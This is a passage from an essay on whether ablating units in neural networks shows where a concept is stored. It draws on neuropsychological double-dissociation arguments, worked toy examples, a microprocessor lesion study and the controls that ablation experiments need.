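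This is much better evidence for localisation than removal alone, since the 20 units are both needed and nearly sufficient at this layer. But the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes. The network recognises a ski resort from a combination of such features, so the selective loss of "ski resort" came from removing units for shared features rather than units devoted to the class. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to many classes were the ones that best matched concepts people can name.

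The other 492 units may still have contained information about ski resorts, even though accuracy was low without the 20. The final layers had learned to rely on those 20 and could not adapt when they were removed. Training new final layers on the remaining 492 units would show how much information was left.

### What a double dissociation rules out

Neuropsychologists have long used the same reasoning to infer the structure of the healthy mind from the abilities that brain-damaged patients lose. They know that one selective loss is not enough to show that the damaged part is specialized for the lost ability. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, because running demands more of the knee.

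A double dissociation answers this objection by adding a second patient with the opposite loss. In a standard example from *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading problems. One could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, while the other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that people have one reading route for spelling rules and another for whole words.

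*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a proof that such a pattern cannot be explained by a single quantity *p* if more of *p* never makes either task harder. Suppose that performance on both tasks depends only on *p*. If patient 1 does worse than patient 2 on the first task, patient 1 must have less *p*. But if patient 1 does better on the second task, patient 1 must have more *p*, which is a contradiction.

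Patients have to be compared with each other on the same task. Suppose patient A scores 80% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the opposite, but A beats B on both, so B may just have less of something that both tasks need. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. The two CoinRun edits avoid this problem because the agent was worse at avoiding one kind of hazard after the first edit than after the second, and the reverse was true for another kind.

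Ruling out a single shared resource does not show that each ability has its own part, because two abilities can use all the same parts and still depend on them to different degrees.

### Whether the undamaged parts work as before

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised what she called the locality assumption, the premise that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. If the others change, a patient's symptoms reflect how the reorganised system works, not only what the lost part did. Farah examined selective impairments in knowledge of living things, in shifting visual attention and in recognising faces. She argued that in all three cases, dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of the healthy mind, in which processing is graded, distributed and interactive.

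Some researchers accepted only part of this argument. *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) replies that one can reject locality without accepting that the brain distributes its representations. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* defends the traditional reasoning for at least one ability, citing a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory for speech sounds, but leaves open whether it also works for knowledge of meanings.

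The locality assumption looks safer in an artificial network, since the researcher usually leaves all the other weights alone. But the other activations can still change. Suppose that one unit normally sends a tree signal of 4, and that a backup unit in a later layer computes ReLU(4 − main signal). The backup's activation is normally 0. The network adds the two signals to decide how much tree to draw:

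| | Main unit | Backup unit | Tree signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Main unit zeroed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the main unit does not change the picture, even though that unit supplied the entire signal before the ablation, because the backup unit compensates immediately, without retraining. A search for active tree units would also miss the backup unit, since it is inactive in every unedited picture.

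Normalisation can compensate in a cruder way, because many networks rescale a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. If the activations are (3, 4), with size 5, zeroing the first gives (0, 4). The network then rescales this to (0, 5), which increases the surviving activation by a quarter. This could hide part of a loss if both units serve the same concept, or create a side effect if they serve different ones.

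Networks can recover from much heavier damage if they are retrained. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that retraining could restore performance to within 4 percentage points of the original after about 80% of the filters in the most important layers were removed. Bullinaria warns that relearning can also change which abilities appear damaged. Researchers who want to know where a trained network stores a concept therefore have good reason to test the ablated network without retraining it.

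### Double dissociations without modules

Simulations can test step 3 directly because researchers know how the network is built. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that had learned to read 40 words aloud through their meanings. The network first turned a word's spelling into a rough meaning, then used a loop of "clean-up" units to bring that meaning closer to the correct one. The concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract words.

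Cutting connections on the pathway from spelling to meaning mostly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete words. The network had no separate part for either kind of word. Bullinaria explains that concrete words had richer meanings and so relied more on the clean-up loop, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Malharin and colleagues add that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit.

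Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that links spelling directly to meaning. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections either between spelling and meaning or among the meaning units. Damage between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units hurt only concrete words disproportionately, so even this simple network had developed some division of labour.

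A copy counted as dissociated if it did worse on one kind of word than the other, even if both were impaired. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, some will do worse on each kind by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar argument, attributing apparent double dissociations in a single-route network to the tails of a bell curve. Someone who selects the two most extreme patients from a large group will find opposite deficits even if every patient has the same kind of damage.

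Bullinaria defends a more limited version of the traditional inference. He argues that single units in small networks can act as modules and produce misleading double dissociations. To detect this, he compares each hidden unit's contribution to an output with the total of all contributions. In a network with 30 hidden units, large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out, so many single contributions were larger than the total and removing one could change the answer. With 100 hidden units this was rare, and the network showed single dissociations instead of double ones, with irregular items failing before regular ones.

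Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's network is mostly about the word "module". The two damage sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not one calls them modules. He also allows, as an exception to his own rule, that uniform damage to a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on the original simulations, concludes that double dissociation can't in general reliably reveal cognitive structure, though particular deficits can still count against particular theories.

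Ablation researchers hope to find what Bullinaria treats as an artefact, a single unit that acts as a module. They must distinguish such a unit from one that only contributes more than its neighbours.

### Four units and two abilities

Suppose that a network has four units, *h*₁ to *h*₄, each with an activation of 1, and two abilities:

A = 3*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄
B = *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄

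Each ability works if its sum is 4 or more.

| Units removed | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, works | 6, works |
| *h*₁ | 3, fails | 5, works |
| *h*₂ | 5, works | 3, fails |
| *h*₃ | 5, works | 5, works |
| *h*₃ and *h*₄ | 4, works | 4, works |
| *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ | 3, fails | 1, fails |

Removing *h*₁ breaks only A, and removing *h*₂ breaks only B. This perfect double dissociation does not show that A is located in *h*₁ and B in *h*₂, because every unit contributes to both abilities, including *h*₃, whose removal alone seems to do nothing. A, for example, needs *h*₁ and at least one of the other three units, so it fails if *h*₁ is the only unit left.

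The pattern also depends on each ability's margin. No single removal would break either ability if the sums had to reach only 3, while removing any one unit would break both if they had to reach 6. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a test that records only success or failure partly measures how close the network was to failing before the removal.

This example fully satisfies steps 1 and 2 but doesn't support the strong form of localisation. It supports the weaker claim that A depends more on *h*₁ than on any other unit. Much of the evidence from real networks is of this kind.

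### Transistors that stopped one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the lesion method to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor of an early Atari games console. They then disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

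Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped only one or two. Some stopped exactly one game, which by the reasoning of step 3 would make them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two binary digits. One game may need a certain circuit at startup and another may not, but the circuit has nothing to do with the games' content, such as gorillas or aliens. Testing different games would probably have produced a different list of special transistors.

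Matching activity to a concept did no better. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the researchers knew that none of those they displayed was directly involved in setting that brightness. A search like the one for tree units could have led researchers to label them "brightness transistors".

The comparison with neural networks has limits. Engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, whereas training can produce units that respond specifically to trees or buzzsaws. A whole game is also a much broader category than a buzzsaw, more like "ski resort", which depends on units for snow and mountains that other classes also use. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers would learn more from lesions if the processor repeated a single operation, such as the same sum. The equivalent for a network is to test one concept in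 tasks that otherwise differ as much as possible. If ablating a set of units stops the agent from seeing buzzsaws in several different games, it is harder to attribute the loss to something peculiar to one game.

### Controls for each step

To show that an ablation removes a concept, researchers need a full-loss baseline, the result they would get if the network had lost the concept entirely. The invisible buzzsaws provided one for CoinRun. A generator needs a different baseline, because a segmentation network may report trees in pictures that contain none. Researchers could train a second generator on churches without trees and count the tree pixels the segmentation network finds in the second generator's pictures.

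Researchers also need to ablate random sets of the same size. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. It is best to draw many random sets whose units are about as active as the chosen ones, because zeroing inactive units has no effect.

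Step 3 needs insertion as well as removal, because a part may be necessary without being sufficient. In the four-unit network, switching *h*₁ on gives A a sum of only 3 if the other units are off, so A fails, but raises the sum from 3 to 6 if they are already on, so A works. Step 3 therefore has to test insertion in different contexts, as Bau and colleagues did with the door units.

Lesioning units in combination, as in the Space Invaders network, can reveal backup routes and functions that units share. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) disabled many combinations of units in a small network that predicts a time series, and calculated each unit's contribution over time with a version of the Shapley value. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, yet it contributed a great deal to the output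 because later operations amplified its signal. Researchers who lesion only combinations of the most active units could miss a unit like this.

The number of combinations limits this control. The layer that Hilton and colleagues edited has 32 channels, so all 496 pairs can be tested. A layer of the church generator has 512 units and 130,816 pairs, and the generator may well have more than two routes for producing trees. Researchers could start by ablating the 20 known tree units, then remove each of the remaining 492 in turn and look for units whose removal reduces the trees much more than it would in the intact network.
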